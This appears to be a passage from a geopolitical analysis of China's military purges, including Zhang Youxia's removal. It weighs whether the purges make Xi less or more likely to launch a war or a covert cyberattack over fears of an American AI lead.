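Zhang Youxia's career makes his removal especially important. He had fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam and was the PLA's most senior officer with combat experience, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). He had also seemed to be Xi's closest military ally. Wu reports that Zhang Shengmin, the commission's one remaining general, has a post in the office that polices military discipline. That experience is more useful for catching corrupt officers than for judging whether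 an attack on American computer networks would work.

One view is that these purges make early action less likely. They are part of China's biggest military purge in half a century, according to The Straits Times in July. In August, many senior posts seemed to be held only by acting or unconfirmed officers, according to *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026), by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Ruby Osman, an analyst at the Tony Blair Institute in London, told The Straits Times it was hard to imagine upheaval on this scale not causing problems for complex operations, including a full war over Taiwan. James Char, a scholar in Singapore, did not expect Xi to fill the commission's top panel until the Party congress in late 2027. But officials in Beijing say that removing corrupt officers makes the PLA stronger.

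The other view is that the purges make a bad decision more likely, because fewer people will tell Xi what he does not want to hear. A general who can lose his career for being "disloyal and dishonest" has to consider how an unwelcome warning will sound. Officers might then exaggerate to Xi how ready the PLA is, or how easily China could hide a cyberattack on American laboratories. But the same fear could also make war less likely, if it stopped an officer from telling him that China had fallen badly behind in AI.

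Both effects are probably real, but they matter at different times. In an ordinary year, missing commanders and untested replacements are good reasons for Xi to put off a major war. In a crisis, when he might have only hours to decide, his staff could be too frightened to give him the advice that would hold him back. Poor readiness also limits some operations more than others. A landing on Taiwan needs every service to work together, but a few hundred specialists could carry out a covert cyberattack even if half the army's senior posts were empty.

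The officers' own advice is harder to predict. Some people expect them to press for an attack, as American generals pressed for air strikes on Cuba in 1962. Those who expect this point to the officers' manuals, which emphasize taking the initiative, and to officers such as Lieutenant General Zheng Shenxia, who have openly argued for preemption. But the manuals cover how to fight once the Party has decided on war, and Zheng was writing about Taiwan.

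Others expect PLA officers to hold back because they doubt their own forces. There is more evidence for this view, including the PLA's complaints about the "five incapables" and its specialists' doubts about military AI. Officers have reasons to exaggerate these weaknesses, such as winning larger budgets, but the complaints have continued for years and cover much more than equipment.

China's history also suggests that the leader's own view matters more than his generals'. In October 1950, several of Mao's senior colleagues doubted that China should enter the Korean War, and Lin Biao, one of his best commanders, declined to lead the troops. Mao sent them anyway. If Xi became convinced that an American lead in AI threatened the Party's survival, cautious officers might find it even harder to stop him, because he has already purged some of the military's most senior officers.
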